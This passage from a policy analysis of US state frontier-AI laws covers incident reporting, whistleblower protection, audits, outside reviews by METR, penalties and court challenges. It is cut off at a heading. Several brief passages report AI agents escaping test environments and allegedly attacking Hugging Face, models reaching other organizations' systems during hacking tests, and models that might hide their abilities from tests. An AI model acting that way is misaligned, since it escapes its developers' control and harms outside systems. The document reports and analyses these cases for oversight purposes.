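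Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety or security. They would keep most reports short and require demanding disclosures only for a narrower set of events. If a quick report would interfere with the company's response to the event, the company could send a simple notice first and the details later. They also want regulators to be able to adjust the rules. New York's AI office can consider additional reporting requirements, so it may fill some of the gaps without new legislation.

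Reports from victims and other outsiders can reveal incidents that a company has little incentive to look for. Hugging Face could have reported the attack to California, because the Act lets any member of the public file a report. But the emergency office has to review only developers' reports.

#### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

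The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots had reason to distrust it because the FAA could also punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can now report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

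An AI version of aviation's confidential incident reporting could let an engineer admit, with protection from penalties, that they set up a test environment badly before an agent escaped from it. The state laws offer no such protection. Their incident reports come mainly from companies, and officials can pass them to the attorney general, who enforces the law. Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain than in aviation, because readers could often guess which of a handful of developers a report concerned. California's yearly public summary, which must be anonymous, will have the same problem.

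#### Nuclear event notices

Nuclear power is a closer match in size, with a few dozen American plants. Operators have to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and send a written report on many events within 60 days. They also have to report some conditions that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if nobody needed the system at the time. The commission publishes the notices. Operators can retract a notice if they later find that the event did not qualify, which makes it easier to report before they have all the facts.

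Nuclear history also shows that a report is useful only if someone acts on it. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators mistakenly cut off emergency cooling water, but the plant escaped serious damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same thing could happen again, but the company did not pass the warning on to other plants. In March 1979 a similar sequence led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

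### Whistleblower protection

Incident reports depend on a company recognizing an incident and admitting it. SB 53 therefore also protects some employees who speak up. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee", or use a contract or policy to silence one, for disclosing either of these:

- the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
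- the company has violated the Act

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but does not have to be right. The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or, more surprisingly, to the emergency office that receives incident reports.

The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation and pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter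 with directors and officers, except any accused of wrongdoing.

#### Who is left out

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who monitors dangerous tests probably qualifies, but a colleague in sales who sees an alarming message does not. The California Legislature's version history shows that late amendments replaced "employee" with the narrower "covered employee" and removed contractors. The committee noted that outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack models to find weaknesses, therefore have no protection under this chapter. American nuclear and aviation laws protect contractors' employees too.

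*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Business groups, by contrast, had argued that existing law already protected employees who reported violations, that special rules for one industry would cause confusion, and that people would disagree about what counted as a "specific and substantial danger".

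Existing law addresses part of the criticism. SB 53 preserves California's general protection for employees who report violations of the law, including those who are not covered employees. Because the Act requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, a programmer who reports a violation of a framework could rely on that general protection.

The gap concerns dangers that do not break any law. A programmer outside the safety team who thinks a lawful experiment could cause a catastrophe lacks the new protection. This gap is important because clearly risky actions may not violate existing laws, as the California Report warned in a passage the committee quoted. Still, "illusion" is too strong a word for the protection that safety staff receive.

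#### Illinois and New York

Illinois protects the same group of employees and also lets them report to its emergency agency. Illinois and California both require the same anonymous internal channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's as an improvement on California's law. Illinois's statute is otherwise weaker than California's because it has no special burden of proof, no rule on legal fees, and no right for individuals to sue, and its main penalties do not mention retaliation. An employee would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

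The Illinois statute also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employees' reports made "under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Legislators should correct this, because employees may be less willing to report a danger if they fear the report could become public.

The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although an earlier version prohibited retaliation. New York's general labor law still protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore have better protection than one in California. But New York does not require AI developers to set up an anonymous channel for these reports.

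## Checking that what companies publish is true

California's law gives nobody the job of checking what developers publish, which is why whistleblowers matter so much. Outsiders could not have run xAI's private biology test, for example, so a false result would have been illegal but hard to detect. The law does not require any official to ask for the underlying data, and the attorney general would need a reason to investigate, such as an employee's complaint, a leak to a journalist or a result that looked too good.

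A ban on false statements also does little about honest mistakes, because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had turned up three incidents in which its models gained access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company found them in August while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluation group. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

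Honest companies lose something too when nobody checks, because readers have no good way to tell a careful report from a careless one.

### Reviews by invitation

The lightest check is a review the company agrees to. METR has carried out several for Anthropic, and they show that a review's usefulness depends heavily on its terms.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods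 would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reader of the public report could not have discovered that last point. The reasons for the agreement also matter. If the risk is low only because the models are not capable enough to do much harm, the conclusion may not hold for the next model.

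Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, though, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the report's evidence supported its conclusion but could not check that evidence against the company's records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

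METR had much more access for two documents it published on November 5 about using AI to speed up AI research. One of them, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic used its right to redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and whether the missing material affected the findings.

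Greater access therefore gave METR a better basis for its conclusions but made them harder for the public to check. Readers had to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR does not sell the models, but it makes METR's independence very important.

METR's position is not ideal in this respect. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary. The agreement was unpaid, so METR had no fee to lose, but it could still lose its access. There is little sign that this has made METR timid. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.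 METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version as a result.

The main weakness of an invited review is that a company with something to hide can choose not to invite anyone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside companies, covered the four companies that took part: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### The White House accord

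On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed a White House accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as focusing on independent audits and internal controls. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed to form internal safety teams by then, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance.

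The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31, even if the auditor took three years to report. The accord could still be useful, because it gives auditors six wealthy customers one year before any state requires an audit.

### Certified private verifiers

A government can also give companies a reason to accept a check without forcing them to. Before his paper with Ramakrishnan, Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed the following bargain:

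1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer can choose one of these bodies, which certifies that the developer meets its published safety and security standards and audits it every year.
3. In return, nobody can sue the developer in tort (for injury or damage) over other people's misuse of its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
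4. The private body can withdraw a developer's protection, and the commission can withdraw the private body's license.

Ball wanted to replace lawsuits because he thought they would leave the first AI safety standards to judges and juries with no special expertise. He also pointed out that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Developers would value the protection from lawsuits, so many might volunteer. But someone hurt by a model's misuse could no longer sue a developer that had been merely careless, so the public would rely heavily on the private body to do its job.

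Several private bodies would compete, and developers might choose the most lenient one. Ball answered that if the commission revoked a body's license, all of that body's clients would lose their protection. A careful company would then avoid a lenient body, because a disaster caused by another client could expose it to lawsuits.

This threat might work less well in an industry with so few companies. If one body certified half of the leading developers, the commission might hesitate to revoke its license, because several companies that had done nothing wrong would lose their legal protection. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its clients had to find a new auditor. Under Ball's plan, an AI company in that position would also lose its legal protection.

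#### California's version

California's SB 813 was originally close to this bargain. The California Senate Rules Committee (2026) lists Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his plan, as the bill's source. The law firm Pillsbury thought the 2025 version might let a certified developer use its certificate as a defense in court. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a later version would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards and more advanced safety standards.

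Newsom signed a much weaker version on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which has neither the commission nor the legal defense. The state's Government Operations Agency will set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether these organizations have enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. The organizations can charge market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must have procedures for suspending an organization that misleads it or has serious conflicts of interest. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification of AI, after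 Connecticut and Virginia.

No developer has to hire one of these organizations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. California has therefore kept Ball's certifiers but removed most of the incentive to use them. A developer might still want an audit to reassure customers or to show a court that it took care. For now, the law may mainly be useful for deciding which organizations are qualified, and other states could use those decisions.

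### The yearly audit in Illinois

SB 315 makes the check compulsory by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's text requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the findings. However, the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep its client has some reason to be lenient, as do accountants who audit listed companies.

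#### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency reports. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor mainly checks whether the company keeps its promises and does not judge whether they are good enough. For example, xAI could have passed an audit of its lax limit on dishonesty as long as it ran the test properly and the model stayed within the limit.

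The same section prohibits false statements and allows only necessary redactions, so the audit covers those rules too. The auditor can compare the unredacted documents with the published ones, which California does not require anyone to do. But the duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section. The auditor would check whether a developer followed its own procedures for handling incidents, but not necessarily whether it reported them to the state.

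The report must describe any material deviation from the rules, the reason for it and how the company could improve. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. This could be the most informative part, because a developer is unlikely to disclose in its own documents that the sales team can overrule its head of safety.

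#### What the public and the state see

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The audit section does not give officials a right to the unredacted report. Elsewhere, the Act exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. Legislators could remove the doubt about officials' access by giving the attorney general access to the unredacted report.

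The audit section also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The developer must hire an auditor every year, but the 30 days start only when the report arrives.

Developers can also restrict how auditors work, for example by making them read documents on site or banning them from making copies and taking notes. These limits make secrets harder to steal, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes.

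The law firm Cooley warns that regulators may use audit reports to guide their investigations and as evidence in enforcement cases, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in audits. Fear of a bad report might make a company fix problems before the auditor arrives, but it might also make the company put less in writing.

### Does anyone know how to audit a frontier developer?

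California and New York both considered compulsory audits and then dropped them. California's would have begun in 2030. New York's audit requirement was "quietly stripped" from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed Illinois's SB 315, arguing that its audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, even though it would subject them to audits.

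Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) makes the same objection. It predicts that audits without licensing or oversight of the auditors would be inconsistent or even meaningless, and would create enormous uncertainty for companies. (Meta and Amazon are on the group's corporate advisory council.)

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that audits do not begin until 2028, which leaves time to develop methods, and that the requirement will encourage people to enter the field. It adds that checking whether a company followed its own framework is a fairly modest task that does not require agreement on how to measure safety. It also wants the Illinois agency to publish nonbinding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

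The history of accounting supports both sides. In 1933, Congress required independent audits of companies selling new securities. The American accounting profession developed around that requirement, and did not formally adopt general auditing standards until the late 1940s. But in 1938, the McKesson & Robbins scandal revealed that auditors had approved a drug company's accounts without checking its inventory, millions of dollars of which did not exist.

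The objection is therefore a good reason to expect poor audits at first, but a weaker reason not to start. Auditors can also do some routine checks without settling any scientific questions, such as whether a company ran a test on the date it claimed or whether the right person approved a release. It is much harder to judge whether the test would have caught a model that was hiding its abilities.

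Vague promises are a more serious problem. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that nobody can meaningfully audit a statement that a company "may" ask outside experts for advice. Audits also give companies another reason to avoid definite promises.

### Evaluators inside the company

Unlike a yearly auditor, who arrives after most of the important decisions have been made, an embedded evaluator works inside the company for long periods and can see unreleased models, talk to staff and raise a concern before a release. Bank supervisors similarly keep teams at the largest banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at power plants.

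On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom ordered officials in California's *Executive Order N-9-26* to recommend by November 16 whether the law should require all large frontier AI developers to have designated verification organizations on site to carry out periodic audits and evaluations. He also asked whether to require outside verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The order does not impose either requirement, and California would need to change its laws to do so.

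The order also moved the deadline for the SB 813 criteria from January 1, 2028, to May 1, 2027. That is eight months before the first audits in Illinois, so a California designation could help an auditor show it is competent to work there.

Embedded evaluators would have fewer of the problems that METR had in October, when it could see only a finished report. But people who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, which is one reason the nuclear regulator rotates its inspectors. Embedded evaluators would also learn secrets valuable to competitors and foreign governments. And the problems they find may still go uncorrected, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed.

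### A self-regulatory body for AI

The most ambitious proposals would create a permanent organization that checks developers and also writes rules for them. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), published by Lawfare, describes how an AI version could work. Google has endorsed the structure, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a plan for a similar regulator that would report to the SEC.

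#### How it would bind developers

Membership would be compulsory for American companies with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations. The body's rules would have the force of law once a government agency approved them. Its staff would examine how members choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models, including those that a developer uses only internally, would have to pass safety tests before deployment. A company could appeal a decision to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court.

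Thomas would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department. The supervisor could ask the industry for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate, which would give the industry a reason to write serious rules.

Thomas expects a private body to be faster and more expert than a government agency, partly because it could pay engineers about $1 million a year. Congress could in theory let an ordinary agency pay that much, but he argues that it never has.

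#### The risk of capture

An industry body might end up serving its members, so Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three seats on the board. Members would elect the industry's representatives instead of having one seat per company, and new governors would need support from a majority of both groups. The supervisor, not the industry, would decide which companies had to join, because established companies might otherwise set the membership rules to suit themselves. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so that no single developer could threaten its budget.

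These are sensible protections, but FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and an AI body might have fewer than ten. Elections do little to dilute a company's influence when it has one of eight votes. Thomas argues that members will want the body to scrutinize their rivals. That seems right when a rule affects companies differently, but the companies may all prefer weak rules on a risk they share.

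The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more that the government will gradually take over from private bodies. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas said the government would keep its shotgun "behind the door" while the stock exchanges led. Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after the exchanges fell short in some areas. The private bodies survived, but the SEC increasingly controlled their rules and reviewed their decisions.

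Cato argues that the Constitution bars Congress from giving coercive power to a private organization without government supervision, but that close supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not expel a member through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could keep a company's main product off the market would face the same objection.

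Cato instead proposes several specialized private bodies, each under an existing agency. One for hacking might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the health department. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. The private bodies could test and audit, but the government would have to make any decision to block a model or impose a penalty, or at least review it before it took effect.

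Leaving coercion to the government is a good idea, and Thomas also lets only the government impose the heaviest penalties. Dividing supervision by subject is riskier, because it is not clear which specialized body would deal with a developer losing control of its own agents, or with two models that are dangerous only in combination. AIG's near-collapse in 2008 showed the danger of dividing supervision this way.

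### Is verification still a minimal intervention?

One way to answer is to ask whether an honest company with very weak safety promises would pass.

| Arrangement | Can a developer refuse? | Would honesty about weak promises be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Invited review | Yes | There is no pass mark, but the reviewer can criticize the promises |
| Ball's plan | Yes, but it gives up protection from lawsuits | No, it must meet the private body's standards |
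| SB 813 | Yes | It depends on the verifier's methods |
| SB 315 | No | Yes, if it covers the required topics and does what it promised |
| FINRA-type body | No | No, it must follow binding rules and pass tests |

The Illinois audit is still minimal by this test, because it lets the developer set its own level of safety and makes the existing duties to publish and tell the truth easier to enforce. Securities law similarly requires audited accounts without requiring a company to make a profit. A supporter of light regulation could reasonably see the audit as part of disclosure.

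The opposite answer is that verification rarely stays this limited. An Illinois auditor has to judge what counts as "substantial" compliance and whether senior staff have enough authority. If two or three firms do all the audits, their checklists could become the industry's rules without a vote in any legislature. Vague promises add to the pressure for broader checks, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants other states to set substantive standards for what makes a framework adequate. California is already considering a further step. One option in Newsom's order would have companies' documents verified under standards that a verification organization considers adequate, so a private firm would help decide how much safety the law requires.

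The first answer is more persuasive for SB 315 as enacted, because a developer can release a model even if the auditor's opinion is unfavorable. It would be much less persuasive if a state required a favorable audit before release, because that requirement would effectively be a license.

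## Penalties, court challenges and federal override

An audit or a whistleblower can show that a developer broke the law, but someone then has to enforce it. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are small compared with the revenue of the companies that would pay them.

### What a violation costs

Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) reproduces California's penalty section. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, does not report an incident, or does not follow its own framework.

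New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). That section also bars private individuals from suing under the RAISE Act. Illinois has the same maximums, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

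A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns about $95,000 a minute:

**$50 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes ≈ $95,000 per minute**

It therefore earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. The table applies the same calculation to other maximum penalties.

| Law or proposal | Maximum penalty | Time a $50 billion company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
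| Amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | $3 million per repeat violation | About 32 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day | About 2.7 days, for a violation that lasts a year |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |

If breaking a promise in its framework let this company release a model a week early, and the early release raised that week's revenue by 1%, the company would gain about $9.6 million. If the chance of getting caught were one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $96 million for the violation to lose money on average. The state maximums are larger relative to revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, which earns $1 million in about 17 hours, but even that company could treat the fine as a business expense.

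The total also depends on how a court counts violations, which California's penalty section does not explain. A developer that ignores its framework for 100 days may have broken the law once or 100 times. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act treats each day as a separate violation. It also lets the U.S. attorney general ask a court to order compliance, whereas California's section provides only for monetary penalties. The federal penalties would apply to every frontier developer, not just the large ones.

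### Pressure from customers, investors and courts

A developer may follow the law for reasons other than the fine. Employees could leave if it were found to have lied about safety, and large customers could write compliance with the framework into their contracts, which would let them end those contracts if the developer violated it.

Investors have more direct power over listed companies, because they can sue over false statements that affected the share price. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Shareholders alleged that Massey had misled them about its safety record, and the company's new owner settled the case for $265 million, far more than the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. An AI developer's framework would give investors many statements to examine. But shareholders normally sue after the share price has fallen, so a hidden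 danger that has not yet hurt anyone may not lead to a case.

People hurt by a model could also cite the framework in a negligence suit. Courts often let a jury consider a company's violation of its own safety rules, though a violation does not usually prove negligence by itself. New York's courts, however, do not count breaking an internal rule as evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. That seems a sensible way to avoid punishing a company for setting high standards, but it does not protect a company that misleads its customers about whether it follows its rules.

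### California's suit against OpenAI

California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies on general laws much older than SB 53. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53.

In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. According to the complaint, those assurances were misleading because OpenAI did not follow its own policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. No court has yet decided whether either accusation is true.

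The general laws have several advantages over SB 53 for a prosecutor:

- **They cover more statements.** SB 53's ban applies to statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements about any part of a business.
- **Good faith is not a complete defense.** SB 53 exempts statements that a company reasonably believed. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone.
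- **A court can order changes.** The complaint asks for an injunction and for abatement, which means removing the nuisance, as well as for penalties.
- **The penalties can add up.** The maximum is $2,500 per violation, but courts may count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court left Johnson & Johnson owing about $302 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh.

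At $2,500 per violation, 400 violations of the older law would carry a total penalty of $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The older law may therefore deter large developers more than SB 53, which legislators wrote for them.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as misleading ones, so the attorney general can use it to enforce other statutes, and SB 53 could be one of them. The attorney general might even be able to sue a smaller frontier developer that ignored SB 53, although SB 53's own penalties apply only to large developers.

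The nuisance claim is less predictable. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of many people, traditionally through problems such as polluted air or blocked roads. California governments won a nuisance case against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes that they knew was dangerous, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. But a California trial judge rejected a similar case against opioid makers in 2021. OpenAI could argue that attacks on particular computer systems did not harm the public as a whole. The state responds that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

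#### How a safety claim becomes evidence

A company's published safety claims can help a prosecutor. A promise to monitor every test is evidence of deception if the company doesn't keep it, and a warning that its models could attack other computers is evidence that it knew about the danger. The complaint uses both kinds of evidence and notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

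SB 53 already gives developers a reason to avoid definite promises in their frameworks, and the general ban on misleading statements extends that incentive to everything else they publish. A company's claim that its security team monitors every hacking test is false if a single test goes unmonitored, but if the company says only that it aims to apply appropriate monitoring, a prosecutor needs evidence about what was appropriate. Courts also often dismiss very general claims as "puffery" that no reasonable customer would rely on.

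A similar problem has already affected what companies tell investors. In 1995 Congress protected companies from some lawsuits over predictions that turned out to be wrong, as long as they added meaningful warnings. Companies responded with long lists of warnings that few investors read.

There is little evidence so far that lawsuits have made AI safety frameworks vaguer. xAI removed its two numerical limits months before California sued OpenAI, so the lawsuit cannot explain the change. Vague language is not a complete defense either, since California also challenges OpenAI's assurances that it had "appropriate safeguards" and "robust monitoring". But companies still have an incentive to be vague, and it gets stronger as penalties rise. Higher fines would therefore work best alongside a duty to make measurable promises. Legislators could also reduce the penalty for companies that promptly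 report breaking one.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

Federal officials can use published safety claims in the same way, because the Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. An inquiry does not show that either company did anything wrong. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

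### The free-speech objection

A law that requires a company to publish information regulates the company's speech, so the company can challenge the law under the First Amendment. LawAI, a legal research group, explains that the result can depend on how strictly the court examines the law.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that the state could require him to disclose that possibility. Under *Zauderer*, a government can compel businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome.

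If the speech is not commercial, a court will usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must then prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to serve that interest.

#### X Corp. v. Bonta

The California law AB 587 required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report twice a year on their content moderation. In the reports, companies had to explain whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, challenged the law in court.

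In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that X was likely to win its challenge to the reports on content categories. The court applied strict scrutiny because deciding what counts as hate speech is a matter of opinion on a controversial subject, and because the reports did not propose a sale. It did not strike down the duty to publish terms of service. In 2025 California settled the case and agreed not to enforce the challenged reporting rules.

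A month before the X ruling, the same court ruled against part of a California children's privacy law in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. The law required online businesses to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the risk. This law looks more like SB 53, because it also made companies assess a danger and describe a response. The important difference is that the danger came from what people might read or watch, so the state was in effect asking companies to judge other people's speech.

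#### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

In late 2025 xAI challenged AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law violated the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). His main reason, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), was that the law probably compelled only commercial speech, because information about training data helps potential customers choose between models. A disclosure can therefore be commercial speech even if it does not advertise anything.

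xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* announced a brief supporting the judge's decision on free speech, which argues that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about products. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide from another supporter of the law, expected a ruling by the end of the year. LawAI warns that the court's answer may affect other AI transparency laws and that drafting choices matter more than many policymakers assume.

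#### How SB 53 might fare

SB 53 includes several kinds of compelled speech, and a court could uphold some of them and reject others.

| Duty under SB 53 | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model | Very low | They are plain facts about a product |
| Summarize risk assessments and their results | Fairly low | Test results are facts, but judging "catastrophic risk" involves opinion |
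| Publish a safety framework | Moderate | The company describes its own conduct, but some of it concerns models that it does not sell |
| Send the state private summaries on internal use | Moderate | No customer sees them, though governments often require confidential safety reports |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Low for product claims, higher for public debate | Misleading advertising has no protection, but an executive's opinion about AI policy does |

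The law's vagueness helps California against a compelled-speech claim. A developer chooses its own thresholds and can write that it considers the risk of catastrophe negligible, so the state does not force it to express a view it rejects. X had a stronger complaint because AB 587 named controversial categories and required the company to take a position on them.

Judge Bernal's reasoning applies better to released models than to internal ones. A customer might compare the test results of two models on the market, but cannot choose a model that its developer keeps for its own research. To defend the duties on internal use, California would probably have to argue that it needs the information to protect the public.

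Legislators can make a disclosure law stricter without adding much legal risk if they ask for facts. A requirement to list the tests a developer ran, the scores and the person who approved the release is easier to defend in court than a requirement to explain whether the model threatens humanity, and the answers are easier to check.

#### Trade secrets

xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation by making it reveal trade secrets. CAIDP objects that some of the data came from other people in the first place, but a company can still have a valuable secret in how it selected and combined public material. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property. It also held that a company has a weak claim if it hands over data when the law already allows disclosure. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge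 to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls that law modest on its face, and a high-level summary may reveal little. SB 53 is safer still, because it lets developers redact trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act would allow similar redactions but require developers to send the unredacted version to the federal government, which would make excessive redaction easier to catch.

### Federal preemption

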